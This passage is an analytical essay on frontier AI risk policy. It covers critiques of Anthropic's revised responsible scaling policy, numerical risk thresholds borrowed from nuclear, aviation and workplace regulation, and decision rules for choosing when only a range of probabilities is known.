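GovAI's reviewers disliked version 3 at first but later took a cautiously favourable view. They compare three options for Anthropic. It could have kept its promise and paused, which it believed would put it behind less careful developers. It could have kept the promise and used the exception in the footnote, which would have given it a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. GovAI prefers the third option because a promise the company would not keep misleads everyone who relies on it.

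The comparison is persuasive if the pause was never going to happen, and GovAI admits that it already thought a pause unlikely. But a promise with only a one in five chance of being kept still gives a company some reason to keep it. GovAI accepts that dropping the promise makes the release of unacceptably dangerous models more likely, since a company that broke it would have faced public scrutiny and perhaps government intervention.

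A pause would also have been informative, because a company's claim that its model is too dangerous is hard to dismiss as marketing when the company gives up revenue over it. GovAI doubts that a report which calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies going ahead would have the same effect. But the prospect of losing revenue also discourages assessors from giving a warning, which can distort their estimates. With version 3, Anthropic accepted that warnings would be less credible in return for making them easier to give.

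Mowshowitz praises Anthropic's frankness but is the sharper critic on this point. Anthropic wrote that it believed it could find a remedy for one kind of sabotage and would invest in it "if required". He replies that the company should specify when the remedy is required and commit to it in advance. He no longer takes thresholds literally. He expects a laboratory to reword a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act anyway if a model is plainly dangerous without crossing one. He says Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made what look like good decisions about releases, but he objects to relying on them to keep doing so under growing pressure.

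Precommitment needs someone who can hold the company to it. Anthropic's board could always change the RSP, and the company dropped its general promise to pause while its staff could still foresee having to pause. Anthropic thinks it would be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. GovAI replies that a company that believes this should press harder for regulation. It also worries that competitors will copy the weaker promises but not the reports.

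Some commitments would bind Anthropic without recreating the old pressure on its estimates, because they would not make an honest assessment ruinous. GovAI suggests minimum staffing or spending on the Roadmap's goals, and board approval before Anthropic releases models above a certain level of ability. Another gap is that Anthropic can loosen a threshold without notice, because it only has to publish a new version of the RSP by the day it takes effect. Mowshowitz accepts that rules must sometimes be loosened, but wants a much higher bar for loosening one that a company is about to run into. If a looser threshold took effect only after the next Risk Report, Anthropic would first have to judge its current models by the old wording.

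## Numerical limits on catastrophic risk

Readers can't tell from a rating such as "low" how much risk a company would refuse to accept. Regulators of aircraft, factories and nuclear reactors often state that amount as a number, called a risk threshold. AI companies have mostly avoided such numbers.

### How a limit is built

A limit must specify a harm, a probability, and a period or unit of activity. The period matters because a chance of 1 in 10,000 per year comes to about 0.3% over thirty years. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, point out that whoever sets the limit must also decide which routes to the harm it covers. A limit that covers fewer routes should be stricter, because it covers a smaller share of the total risk. US regulators used to apply a limit of 30 in a million to each of three dangers from a rocket launch (explosive debris,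 toxic release and blast). They replaced these with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three combined, which is about the sum of the earlier limits.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the UK's workplace safety regulator, explained its limits in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). In June 2025 it said that it did not intend to change the principles. The table compares some of HSE's figures with American ones.

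| Activity | Harm | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US airliner | Failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| UK workplace | Death of a particular worker | 1 in 1,000 per year |
| UK workplace | Death of a particular member of the public | 1 in 10,000 per year |
| UK industrial site | 50 or more deaths in one accident | 1 in 5,000 per year |
| US nuclear reactor | Large-scale core melt | 1 in 10,000 per year |

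HSE normally rules out an activity whose risk exceeds its limit, whatever the benefits. This rule differs from maximising expected utility. In the release case, if the model has a 0.2% chance of being dangerous, unguarded release has the greatest expected utility, but a limit of 1 in 1,000 on harms of that size would forbid it. HSE justifies its rule on grounds of fairness, starting from the premise that everyone has a right to a certain level of protection, even if other people would gain a great deal from exposing them to more risk.

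Even when a company is below the limit, HSE expects it to keep the risk of death to any one person "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) until that risk falls to about 1 in a million per year. The company must take a further precaution unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In 2001 HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million. Suppose a safety valve removes a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an accident that would kill 50 people. It prevents 0.005 deaths a year on average, a benefit worth £5,000 a year. If "grossly disproportionate" means more than ten times the benefit, the company must install the valve at any cost up to £50,000 a year.

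ALARP seems to matter more in practice than the limits do, though critics call it vague. HSE says its limits "rarely bite". About 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died at work in 1999/2000, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. ALARP also gives companies less reason to understate a risk, since a company that reports a figure just below the limit still has to pay for precautions.

### Accidents that kill many people

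Regulators often plot limits for large accidents on a frequency-severity curve, which shows the highest acceptable frequency of accidents that kill at least *N* people for each value of *N*. Britain's Health and Safety Executive set one point on this curve, a limit of 1 in 5,000 per year for accidents that kill at least 50 people. It based this limit on a group of industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements.

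The slope of the curve reflects how much worse people think one large accident is than many small ones, so measurement can't settle which slope is right. If the permitted frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, HSE's point implies a limit of 1 in 50,000 per year for 500 deaths and 1 in 500,000 for 5,000. The Dutch nuclear rule is steeper, requiring an accident ten times as deadly to be a hundred times as rare. Its limits are 1 in 100,000 per year for 10 deaths, 1 in 10 million for 100 and 1 in a billion for 1,000.

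Regulators also disagree about how high to set the limit. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, Koessler and colleagues cite a British limit of 1 in 10,000 per year for transporting dangerous substances and a Swiss limit of 1 in a billion for fixed installations and tunnels.

Nobody drew these curves with AI in mind, and HSE warns that its figure may not be valid even for a burst dam. Extending the proportional version of HSE's curve to a billion deaths gives a limit of 1 in 100 billion per year, and the Dutch rule gives 1 in 10²¹. No company could gather evidence that a new technology is that safe.

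### Nuclear safety goals

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began developing numerical goals after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) traces how the agency arrived at its final policy in 1986. The NRC decided that, for an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. Accidents were killing roughly 5 in 10,000 Americans a year, so the first goal comes to about 5 in 10 million a year.

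An engineer can't check a pump against a number like that, so the NRC adopted secondary limits on failures of the plant itself. Severe damage to the reactor core should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, and the containment building should fail in no more than one in ten such accidents.

Even after this work, the NRC decided in 1990 that the uncertainties were too large for its numerical goals to be used as licensing standards. It uses them to judge whether its regulations are strict enough, and plants get their licences by complying with the regulations.

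### Proposals for AI

Koessler and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for AI. A company or regulator would first set a risk threshold. For example, an AI system must not raise the yearly chance of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. It would then model the steps from an AI ability to the harm, and find the level of ability at which the risk would pass the threshold without further safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold that staff use from day to day. The risk threshold should inform the choice of capability threshold but not dictate it, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable.

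They leave the figures blank and think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set them. Most regulators outside AI seem to have copied their limits from other industries. Maritime regulators instead worked out how much benefit would justify one expected death. They took the ratio from aviation and measured benefits by company revenue. Measuring benefits this way would work badly for AI if its main benefits are scientific discoveries that bring AI developers little income.

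At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. The agreement let them base these thresholds on capabilities instead of probabilities, and most of the published frameworks do so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives a score of 0% for expressing risk tolerance in numbers to one framework that uses Google DeepMind's term "critical capability levels". It found no statement of tolerance beyond "severe harm", which the framework does not define.

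### The EU Code and California's definition

The EU's General-Purpose AI *Code of Practice* (2025) gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories that provide the most powerful models promise to set criteria for acceptable risk, assess their models against them, and decide on that basis whether to proceed. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies must define measurable risk tiers in advance, based on what a model can do, but may choose how much risk is acceptable. The Code therefore makes it harder for a company to move its limit just before a launch, though the company can still set a lenient limit at the start.

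Signatories must also estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, but they may do so in words, so a company can comply without publishing a probability. The Code requires a safety margin to allow for weak tests, later improvements to the model and safeguards that may fail. The European Commission could enforce the underlying rules from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

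The figures in California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), specify how severe a harm must be to count as catastrophic, but don't limit how probable it may be. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. HSE's limit covers accidents that kill 50 or more people, and also requires that they happen no more than once in 5,000 years.

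An earlier draft of SB 53, analysed by a California Assembly committee, set the limit for catastrophic risk at more than 100 people. Lowering it to 50 brought more harms within the law but did not change how acceptable any of them were. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that large developers must describe the thresholds they use to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk, and that they choose those thresholds themselves.

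### Mean, median or highest estimate

Suppose a regulator adopts a limit of 1 in 10,000 per year, and five equally credible experts put a model's annual risk at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 2 and 20 in 10,000. The model passes if the regulator uses the median, 0.5, but fails if it uses the mean, about 4.6, or the highest estimate, which is twenty times the limit. The regulator therefore needs to specify which figure it will use before the limit can determine whether the model passes.

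If each expert is equally likely to be right, the probability of disaster is the mean, because each estimate contributes one fifth of its value. Expected-utility calculations require this figure. The median does not depend on how high the highest estimates are. It would still be 0.5 if the last expert had said 2,000 in 10,000, or 20%.

The median and mean of a set of risk estimates can differ greatly. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power within 100 years. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 14.4%.

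Wider uncertainty also raises the mean for a given median. If uncertainty about a risk follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the mean is the median multiplied by exp(σ²/2), where σ measures the spread. The mean is about 2.7 times the median when the 95th percentile is ten times the median, and about 8.5 times the median when the 95th percentile is thirty times the median. Someone who uses the mean therefore already makes some allowance for ignorance.

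A single expert can dominate the mean. With five experts, any one estimate above 5 in 10,000 pushes the mean above the limit, whatever the other four estimates are. An assessor can exploit this to stop a project as easily as another can exploit a vague limit to approve one.

The NRC chose the mean and told its staff to examine the uncertainties around it. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, had made a useful point when it proposed its own goals in 1981. It intended its numbers for mean estimates and said that higher limits would suit more conservative estimates. Comparing the highest estimate with a limit designed for the mean makes the rule stricter without anyone having decided that it should be. (Whether to act on the worst figure in a range at all depends on the rules for choosing when only a range of probabilities is known.)

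### Caution counted twice

Koessler and colleagues suggest giving the parts of an estimate to separate assessors to make it harder to manipulate. For a biological attack, the parts might be the idea, acquisition of the agent, magnification, formulation and release. Suppose there is one attempt a year, and each of five assessors, judging a different stage, gives the attackers a 1 in 10 chance of completing it if they have completed the previous ones. The yearly risk is then 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, which is a tenth of the limit.

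Now suppose that each assessor doubles the figure "to be safe". The risk becomes 0.2⁵, about 1 in 3,100, which is more than three times the limit. Nobody involved believes that number. Each doubling looked modest, but together the five doublings multiplied the estimate by 32.

The limit may also contain a margin. If the regulator would accept 1 in 1,000 but set the limit at 1 in 10,000 to allow for error, the activity passes only if the unadjusted estimate is below about 1 in 320,000, which is a combined margin of 320 that no one chose.

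Doubling the estimate for every stage is also a poor way to find an upper bound. Suppose that 1 in 5 is each assessor's 95th percentile, and that their errors are independent and lognormal. All five assessors are unlikely to have been too optimistic by a factor of two, so the 95th percentile for the whole attack is only about 4.7 times the original estimate (2 to the power √5), or 1 in 21,000, which passes. If the assessors share a mistaken assumption, for example about how much the AI helps at every stage, their errors are correlated and the upper bound moves closer to 1 in 3,100.

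The NRC ran into this problem with its own goals. In 1986, it proposed that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. Four years later, it told staff that their secondary limits must not be so cautious that they accidentally made the policy stricter. But staff found that any definition of "large" would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals it was meant to serve. In 1993, the NRC let them stop working on a definition.

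Caution should normally be applied once, as a stated factor in the limit. Assessors would report a mean and a range with no deliberate safety adjustments, so that people with different limits could use the same estimate. HSE instead builds safety factors into some assessments, and may assume that a suspected carcinogen does cause cancer. This approach is reasonable when there is too little data to calculate a mean, but HSE concedes that decisions based on worst cases can systematically overestimate risks. A regulator that receives estimates with built-in caution should loosen its limit to match, or at least know how much caution was added.

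The simplest way to make caution visible is to calculate the estimate twice and publish both results with the regulator's own margin. In the example, the record would look like this:

| Item | Yearly figure |
|---|---|
| Risk the regulator would accept with perfect information | 1 in 1,000 |
| Published limit, after a margin of 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Estimate without safety adjustments | 1 in 100,000 |
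| Estimate with all five stages doubled | 1 in 3,100 |

A critic who thinks a factor of 10 is too small for a poorly understood technology could then argue for 100 without disputing the estimate. The EU Code's safety margin would also benefit from being kept separate from the estimates. Otherwise, a company could apply the margin to tiers it had already set low, using test results its staff had already read pessimistically, or it could claim credit for a margin that its staff's optimism had cancelled out.

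### Passing the limit by dividing the risk

A company can also meet a limit by dividing up its activities. Suppose it has twenty AI systems, each with a yearly risk of 0.9 in 10,000. Every one passes a limit of 1 in 10,000 per system. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one system causes a disaster is

1 − (1 − 0.00009)²⁰ ≈ 0.18%

This is eighteen times the limit. The company could have reached it without falsifying anything or trying to evade the rule, since a business that sells many specialised models could end up in the same position. The company could also get a similar result by dividing one danger into several and applying the full limit to each.

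Older industries have ways to prevent this. HSE assesses a major industrial activity as a whole, so all the chemical units that one company controls on a site count together. The NRC's advisers supported a principle that no single issue or accident should account for more than about 10% of a numerical goal. Aviation regulators wanted aircraft system failures to cause no more than one serious accident in 10 million flight-hours. They assumed there were about a hundred ways this could happen, so they allowed each one a chance of 1 in a billion per flight-hour.

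Signatories to the EU Code assess the risks "stemming from the model", so a developer could stay under a limit by dividing risk among several models. Anthropic's Risk Reports are better in this respect, since each covers several models. But even with a limit for each company, twenty companies could together create more risk than any one of them is allowed. To control the total, a regulator would have to set a limit for the whole industry and give each developer a share, and the developers would certainly fight over the shares.

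Adding up risks can also be unfair. If a new version of a model replaces an old one, only the new one is in use, so the company shouldn't have to count both. Counting both would discourage a company from replacing a dangerous model with a safer one. Twenty versions of one model are also likely to fail in the same way, so their combined risk may be well below 0.18%.

### Whether the estimates are good enough

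Koessler and colleagues think the main argument against relying on numerical limits is that AI risk estimates are poor. There have been few incidents to learn from, and nobody fully understands why AI systems fail. The relevant information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about potential attackers.

Risk estimates can be poor even for nuclear power, a much older technology than AI. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, compared official accident estimates for Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two nuclear plants in Tennessee with the same design and owner. At first, an accident at Watts Bar was estimated to be about 13 times as likely as one at Sequoyah. After some recalculation, it was estimated to be only twice as likely. The NRC also left sabotage out of its 1983 safety goals because it saw no basis for measuring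 the risk. That decision is even more relevant to AI, because much of the concern about AI is about deliberate misuse by terrorists or hostile states, which resembles sabotage more than equipment failure.

A company that releases a model accepts some level of risk, even if it doesn't name one. If it names no level, it can wait to see any result and then decide that it is acceptable. It may also spend heavily on one danger while tolerating a much greater risk from another, and outsiders can't point to the inconsistency. A numerical limit lets outsiders challenge these choices, but it also makes the company more tempted to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates or make their own.

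Some recent estimates are specific enough to compare with a limit. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked biology and biosecurity experts for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median answer was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, which models had already done. It fell back to 0.4% if AI models also had safeguards and DNA orders were screened.

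These forecasts may be far off, as experts' predictions for the wet-lab trial were. Different groups of forecasters also disagree. In a tournament the Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record on other questions) gave 0.38%.

The forecasters disagree by a factor of eight, but the British and Swiss limits for an accident with 1,000 deaths differ by a factor of 100,000. Extending the proportional version of HSE's curve to 100,000 deaths gives a limit of 1 in 10 million per year. The experts' forecasts imply that AI adds 1.2 percentage points of risk, 120,000 times that limit. HSE's limit applies to one industrial site and the forecast to every AI model in the world, but the added risk would exceed the limit even if the experts had overestimated it a thousandfold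 and it were divided equally among a hundred developers. The experts' baseline risk without such AI, 0.3%, is also far above the limit. Better estimates won't help much until someone decides what limit is reasonable for dangers of this size.

So the estimates are too imprecise for a number to decide close cases, but that doesn't justify leaving the limit unstated. Suppose an estimate could be wrong by a factor of 13 in either direction, as the first comparison of the Tennessee plants might suggest. With a limit of 1 in 10,000, a model with an estimated risk below 1 in 130,000 passes and one above about 1 in 770 fails. Between those figures, the true risk could be on either side of the limit, so the regulator needs a rule for acting on a range of possible risks.

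## Choosing when only a range of probabilities is known

Suppose the evidence in the release case is consistent with any probability from 0.1% to 5% that the model is dangerous. This range includes the break-even point of about 0.33%, so the company needs a further rule to choose between guarded and unguarded release. If the range extends to 10%, delay also becomes a candidate. The table shows what each option is worth at the ends of the two ranges.

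| | At 0.1% | At 5% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguarded release | 8.99 | −40.5 | −91 |
| Guarded release | 6.89 | 1.65 | −3.7 |
| Delay | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each option's expected utility changes linearly with the probability, so its best and worst values over a range are at the endpoints.

### Worst cases and best cases

Under maximin expected utility, the company compares the options at their worst. If *C* is the range of probabilities, the value of an act *f* is

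V(f) = min over P in C of Σ u(f(s)) × P(s)

If the probability could be as high as 5%, guarded release is worth at least 1.65, so the company chooses it. If the probability could be as high as 10%, guarded release could be worth as little as −3.7, so the company delays.

Gilboa and Schmeidler gave this rule its standard foundation in 1989 by changing the axioms behind expected utility. Expected utility theory requires that if one act is better than another, it stays better when a person mixes both with any third act. They required this only when the third act is a sure thing. They also added an axiom of uncertainty aversion, which says that if two acts are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. They proved that anyone who satisfies these axioms and a few routine ones chooses as if applying maximin to a unique set of probabilities.

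In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". The first preference implies that blue has a probability below 1/3 and the second implies that it is above 1/3, so no single credence fits both. Maximin, which chooses the bet with the highest worst-case expected payoff, does fit both. If a winning bet pays $10, the worst expected payoff is $3.33 for red and $0 for blue, and $6.67 for "not red" and $3.33 for "not blue". The urn also shows why someone might prefer a mixture of bets. A bet on blue or yellow alone could have an expected payoff of zero, but a half share in each has an expected payoff of $3.33 whatever the proportion.

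Maximin can require giving up a large possible gain to avoid a small possible loss. If the probability range in the release case is 0.1% to 6.6%, the value of guarded release ranges from 6.89 down to −0.06. A company using maximin would delay, giving up a possible gain of 6.89 to avoid a possible loss of 0.06.

Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise in 1951, which was to take a weighted average of the worst and best cases:

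V(f) = a × (worst expected utility) + (1 − a) × (best expected utility)

The weight *a* measures pessimism, and a weight of 1 gives maximin. With the range from 0.1% to 10%, the company delays if *a* is above about 0.65, guards the model if *a* is between about 0.02 and 0.65, and releases it unguarded if *a* is below about 0.02. Most people would probably find the middle band reasonable, but it is hard to see how anyone would justify choosing 0.6 over 0.7. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) explains that the weight could also vary with the gap between the two cases, or with their ratio, instead of staying constant.

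### Regret

Savage suggested a different use of the worst case, also in 1951. The regret of an act at a given probability is the amount by which it falls short of the best available act:

r(f, P) = max over g of E_P(g) − E_P(f)

Here E_P(f) is the expected utility of *f* if the probability is *P*. Under minimax regret, the company chooses the act whose largest regret is smallest. If the range extends up to 5%, the largest regret is 2.1 for guarded release, 8.99 for delay and 42.15 for unguarded release. If it extends up to 10%, the largest regret is 3.7 for guarded release, 8.99 for delay and 91 for unguarded release. The company chooses guarded release in both cases, although under maximin it would delay in the second.

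This happens because minimax regret counts the benefits the company would lose by delaying a model that was very probably safe. The rule still favours delay when the range is wide enough. If the bottom of the range stays at 0.1%, the company switches to delay once the top passes about 15%. If it can't exclude any probability from 0 to 100%, the largest regret is 100 for guarded release and 10 for delay.

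More awkwardly, the choice between two acts can depend on a third that nobody takes. Suppose the company could also scrap the model and publish a study of its dangers. This loses 1 if the model is safe and gains 70 if it is dangerous, because other developers heed the warning. At the top of the range, 10%, the study has an expected value of 6.1, which raises the largest regret of guarded release to 9.8. The study's largest regret is 9.9, and that of delay is still 8.99. The company should now delay, even though it has learned nothing about the model and will not publish the study. Whoever lists the options can therefore influence the result.

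### Options that are permitted or good enough

The philosopher Isaac Levi thought that ignorance should sometimes leave several options open. An act is E-admissible if at least one probability in the range makes it the best available:

for some P in C, E_P(f) ≥ E_P(g) for every available g

If the probability range extends up to 5%, the company may release the model with or without safeguards, but may not delay. If it extends up to 10%, the company may do any of the three, but this does not mean it is indifferent between them. An indifferent company would choose delay if delay became slightly more attractive, whereas this company could still choose any of the three.

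E-admissibility excludes some compromises. Suppose the company could offer the guarded model to half its customers, at an administrative cost of 0.5. This half release is worth 3 − 53.5p, which is better than delay when *p* is below 5.6% and better than full guarded release when *p* is above 7.5%. No probability makes it the best option, so it isn't E-admissible. But no single alternative beats it across the whole range, so it passes a weaker test called maximality. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares maximality with five other criteria.

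Levi's permissiveness is attractive for an individual risking only her own money, but it is dangerous in a safety framework. A company could cite the most reassuring probability in the range and release the model without safeguards, even though the expected utility could be −91. Levi allowed further conditions, based on the agent's values, to narrow the choice, and a regulator that adopted his rule would have to write those conditions down.

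Policy analysts who work on deep uncertainty often use robust satisficing. They set a level of performance that would be good enough and look for an option that reaches it under as many plausible assumptions as possible. In practice they run each option through a large number of simulated futures, find the conditions in which a promising one fails, and try to redesign it. Put in terms of expected utility, the rule is to choose the act for which

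E_P(f) ≥ m

holds over as much of the range as possible, where *m* is the acceptable minimum.

The result depends on the minimum, *m*. With the range from 0.1% to 10%, delay meets a minimum of 0 at every probability, while guarded release meets it only up to 6.5%. If the minimum is 1, delay never meets it, and guarded release does so up to 5.6%. A slightly higher target thus leads to a less cautious choice. Analysts can also set the target as a limit on regret. If the company will tolerate a regret of up to 4, only guarded release is acceptable across the whole range.

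The table compares what the company may do under each rule.

| Rule | Range 0.1% to 5% | Range 0.1% to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin expected utility | Guard | Delay |
| Hurwicz, with a = 0.5 | Guard | Guard |
| Minimax regret | Guard | Guard |
| E-admissibility | Guard or release unguarded | Any of the three |
| Robust satisficing, minimum 0 | Guard or delay | Delay |
| Robust satisficing, minimum 1 | Guard | Guard |

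Two companies with identical beliefs and identical payoffs can therefore act differently without either having made a mistake in its calculations.

### What a cautious choice reveals

An outsider who sees the company delay can't tell why. The company may believe that the probability could be as high as 10% and use maximin, or it may have a single credence of 7% and maximise expected utility. Or its directors may suspect that whoever supplied the evidence was hiding something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar explanation of Ellsberg's choices, in which people avoid the blue bet because they are used to dealing with others who know more about the odds than they do.

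Economists call missing information about probabilities ambiguity, and they want to separate the ambiguity a person perceives from her attitude to it. Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2004), in *Differentiating ambiguity and ambiguity attitude*, tried to do this using only people's choices. The paper cites an experiment in which 90 pedestrians in Berkeley priced bets about the temperature in two cities. On average they would pay about $41 for a pair of bets on San Francisco that together were certain to win $100, but only $25 for a matching pair on Istanbul. They evidently cared about how little they knew of Istanbul, but the prices don't show how wide a range of probabilities they had in mind or how much they disliked the ambiguity.

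Ghirardato and colleagues say that a person unambiguously prefers *f* to *g* if no hedge reverses her preference, meaning that she still prefers *f* when both acts are mixed, in the same proportion, with any third act. They prove that there is a set of probabilities such that she unambiguously prefers *f* to *g* exactly when *f* has at least as high an expected utility as *g* under every probability in the set. They interpret this set as the ambiguity she perceives. The rest of her behaviour fits a version of Hurwicz's formula in which the weight on the worst case can vary from act to act, and they use that weight to measure her aversion to ambiguity.

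Ghirardato and colleagues' method has to attribute every departure from the orthodox mixing axiom to ambiguity. But people also violate that axiom when they know all the odds, as they do in Allais's puzzle, so someone who likes certainty will appear to have a wider range of probabilities than she does. Conversely, if a company recognises that the probability could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10% but always acts on the midpoint, the method assigns it a single credence of 5.05%. Ghirardato and colleagues acknowledge both problems and invite readers who dislike the term "perception of ambiguity" to use another.

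A company can have a definite range and a definite rule that nobody could work out from its choices. Suppose its range is 0.1% to 10% and it uses Hurwicz's rule with a weight of 0.6 on the worst case. When an act does better if the model is safe, as either kind of release does, the company evaluates it as if the probability of danger were 6.04% (0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 0.1%). When an act does better if the model is dangerous, as an insurance policy might, the company uses 4.06% (0.6 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 10%). A second company that uses maximin with a range of 4.06% to 6.04% would use the same two figures. The two companies will therefore make the same choices whenever the only question is whether the model is safe or dangerous, although the first company's range is five times as wide. The method of Ghirardato and colleagues would assign the narrower range to both.

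Theorists call this problem multiplicity of representation, and Hartmann (2021) discusses how extra axioms affect it. Eichberger, Grant and colleagues (2011) found a related limit in *The α-MEU model*. With finitely many states, the axioms that Ghirardato and colleagues gave for a constant Hurwicz weight hold only if the weight is 0 or 1, so a person who satisfies them must consider only the best case or only the worst.

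### Weighing the probabilities in the range

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, took another route. They noticed that when an economist enlarges the set of probabilities in a maximin model, the change could represent less information or more pessimism. Their own model uses separate functions for the two:

V(f) = Σ μ(P) × φ(E_P(f))

The weight μ(P) is the person's credence that *P* is the right probability. The function φ represents her attitude to ambiguity. If φ is a straight line, she averages the probabilities and maximises expected utility. If it curves downwards, she dislikes not knowing which expected utility is right, much as a risk-averse person dislikes a gamble with known odds.

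Suppose one adviser tells the company that the probability of danger is 0.1% and another tells it 10%, and the company gives each a weight of one half. Guarded release is then worth either 6.89 or −3.7. A company that is neutral about ambiguity averages these to get about 1.6 and guards. Klibanoff and colleagues derive a special case in which aversion stays constant as utility rises:

φ(x) = −e^(−kx) / k

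With k = 0.05, guarded release is as good as a certain gain of 0.9, so the company chooses it. With k = 0.2, it is as bad as a certain loss of 0.8, so the company delays. The choice changes at about k = 0.12. As k grows without limit, the worse figure increasingly determines the choice and the rule approaches maximin.

The company's information and its caution are now separate, explicit quantities, so an analyst can change one while holding the other fixed. With k = 0.2, for example, the company would go back to guarding if it lowered its weight on the second adviser from 50% to 40%.

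To learn μ and φ from behaviour, however, Klibanoff and colleagues have to assume that people can bet on which probability is right and evaluate those bets by expected utility. They also assume that a person's attitudes to risk and ambiguity stay the same when her information changes. They admit that nobody may be able to check which probability was right, and suggest bets on something observable instead, such as which expert turns out to be best informed. Such bets work for a business venture or a forecasting model with a long record, but they are much less useful for a catastrophe. If the two advisers' figures refer to a disaster within a year, a year without one has a 99.9% chance under one figure and a 90% chance under the other, so observing such a year would hardly help to settle the bet.

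The model also requires a weight for each adviser. A company that uses a range because it can't justify a single credence may be just as unable to justify giving each adviser a weight of one half.

Nehring (2016) thinks the difficulty is general, because formal inference alone can't get from a theorem that redescribes a pattern of choices to what someone believes. That seems right. Both models are mainly useful for showing what an honest company would have to disclose, and less for finding out what a company believes when it doesn't say.

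### Prizes that matter more in some states

Even Savage's theory, which gives each event a single probability, has a version of this problem. Savage assumed that a consequence has the same value in whatever state it occurs. In a 1971 letter to Savage, Robert Aumann described a man whose wife is about to have a dangerous operation. The man would rather bet on her survival than on a coin toss, even if he thinks her chances are no better than 50%, because he would have no use for the money if she died. An observer who applied Savage's method would wrongly conclude that he thought she was more likely to survive than not.

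Multiplying a state's probability by some factor and dividing all the utilities in that state by the same factor leaves every expected utility unchanged. Suppose one company gives danger a 1% credence and uses the original payoffs. A second company gives danger a 10% credence, values every outcome in the dangerous state at a tenth of the original figure, and values every outcome in the safe state at 1.1 times the original. For both companies, unguarded release has an expected utility of −0.1 and guarded release has one of 5.93. They would make all the same choices, although the second company thinks danger is ten times as likely.

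Savage's probabilities are unique only because he fixed the utility scale to be the same in every state. Ghirardato and colleagues have the same problem. They assume that people rank outcomes the same way in every state, but the two companies do that and still differ in how much each state matters to them. If a company would care little about money or reputation after a catastrophe, it may act as if it thinks a catastrophe is less likely than it actually believes.

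### Whether a credence should be a single number

These complications would disappear if rational people always assigned a single probability to each claim. *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (Elga 2010) argues that they must, because nobody has found an acceptable rule for acting on a range of probabilities.

In his example, someone offers you two bets on whether it will rain, one straight after the other. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. You know in advance that both offers are coming, you will learn nothing about the weather in between, and you care only about money. Taking both bets guarantees a $5 gain, so it makes no sense to refuse both.

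Anyone with a single credence avoids the mistake of refusing both bets. Bet A is favourable if the chance of rain is below 60%, and Bet B if it is above 40%, so at least one is always worth taking. But if your range is 10% to 80%, a permissive rule such as Levi's allows you to refuse Bet A and then Bet B.

Elga considers several repairs. You could act on the midpoint of the range, 45%, but if your evidence is too weak to support exactly 45%, it is also too weak to set an exact price for a bet. You could narrow your range after refusing Bet A, but turning down a bet is not evidence about the weather. Or you could plan to take Bet B if you refuse Bet A. Elga replies that by the time you are offered Bet B, its possible payoffs are the same whether or not you were ever offered Bet A. If refusing Bet B would be reasonable when it is the only bet offered, it should also be reasonable after you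 have refused Bet A.

Elga originally counted maximin among the rules that fail. Sahlin and Weirich defended it in *Unsharp sharpness*, and Elga (2012) conceded the point in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*. A person who uses maximin can foresee her own choices. If she takes Bet A, she will also take Bet B, because that turns a possible loss into a certain $5. If she refuses Bet A, she will also refuse Bet B and end up with nothing. So she takes Bet A. Elga notes that maximin has other surprising results, such as sometimes requiring people to pay to avoid relevant information.

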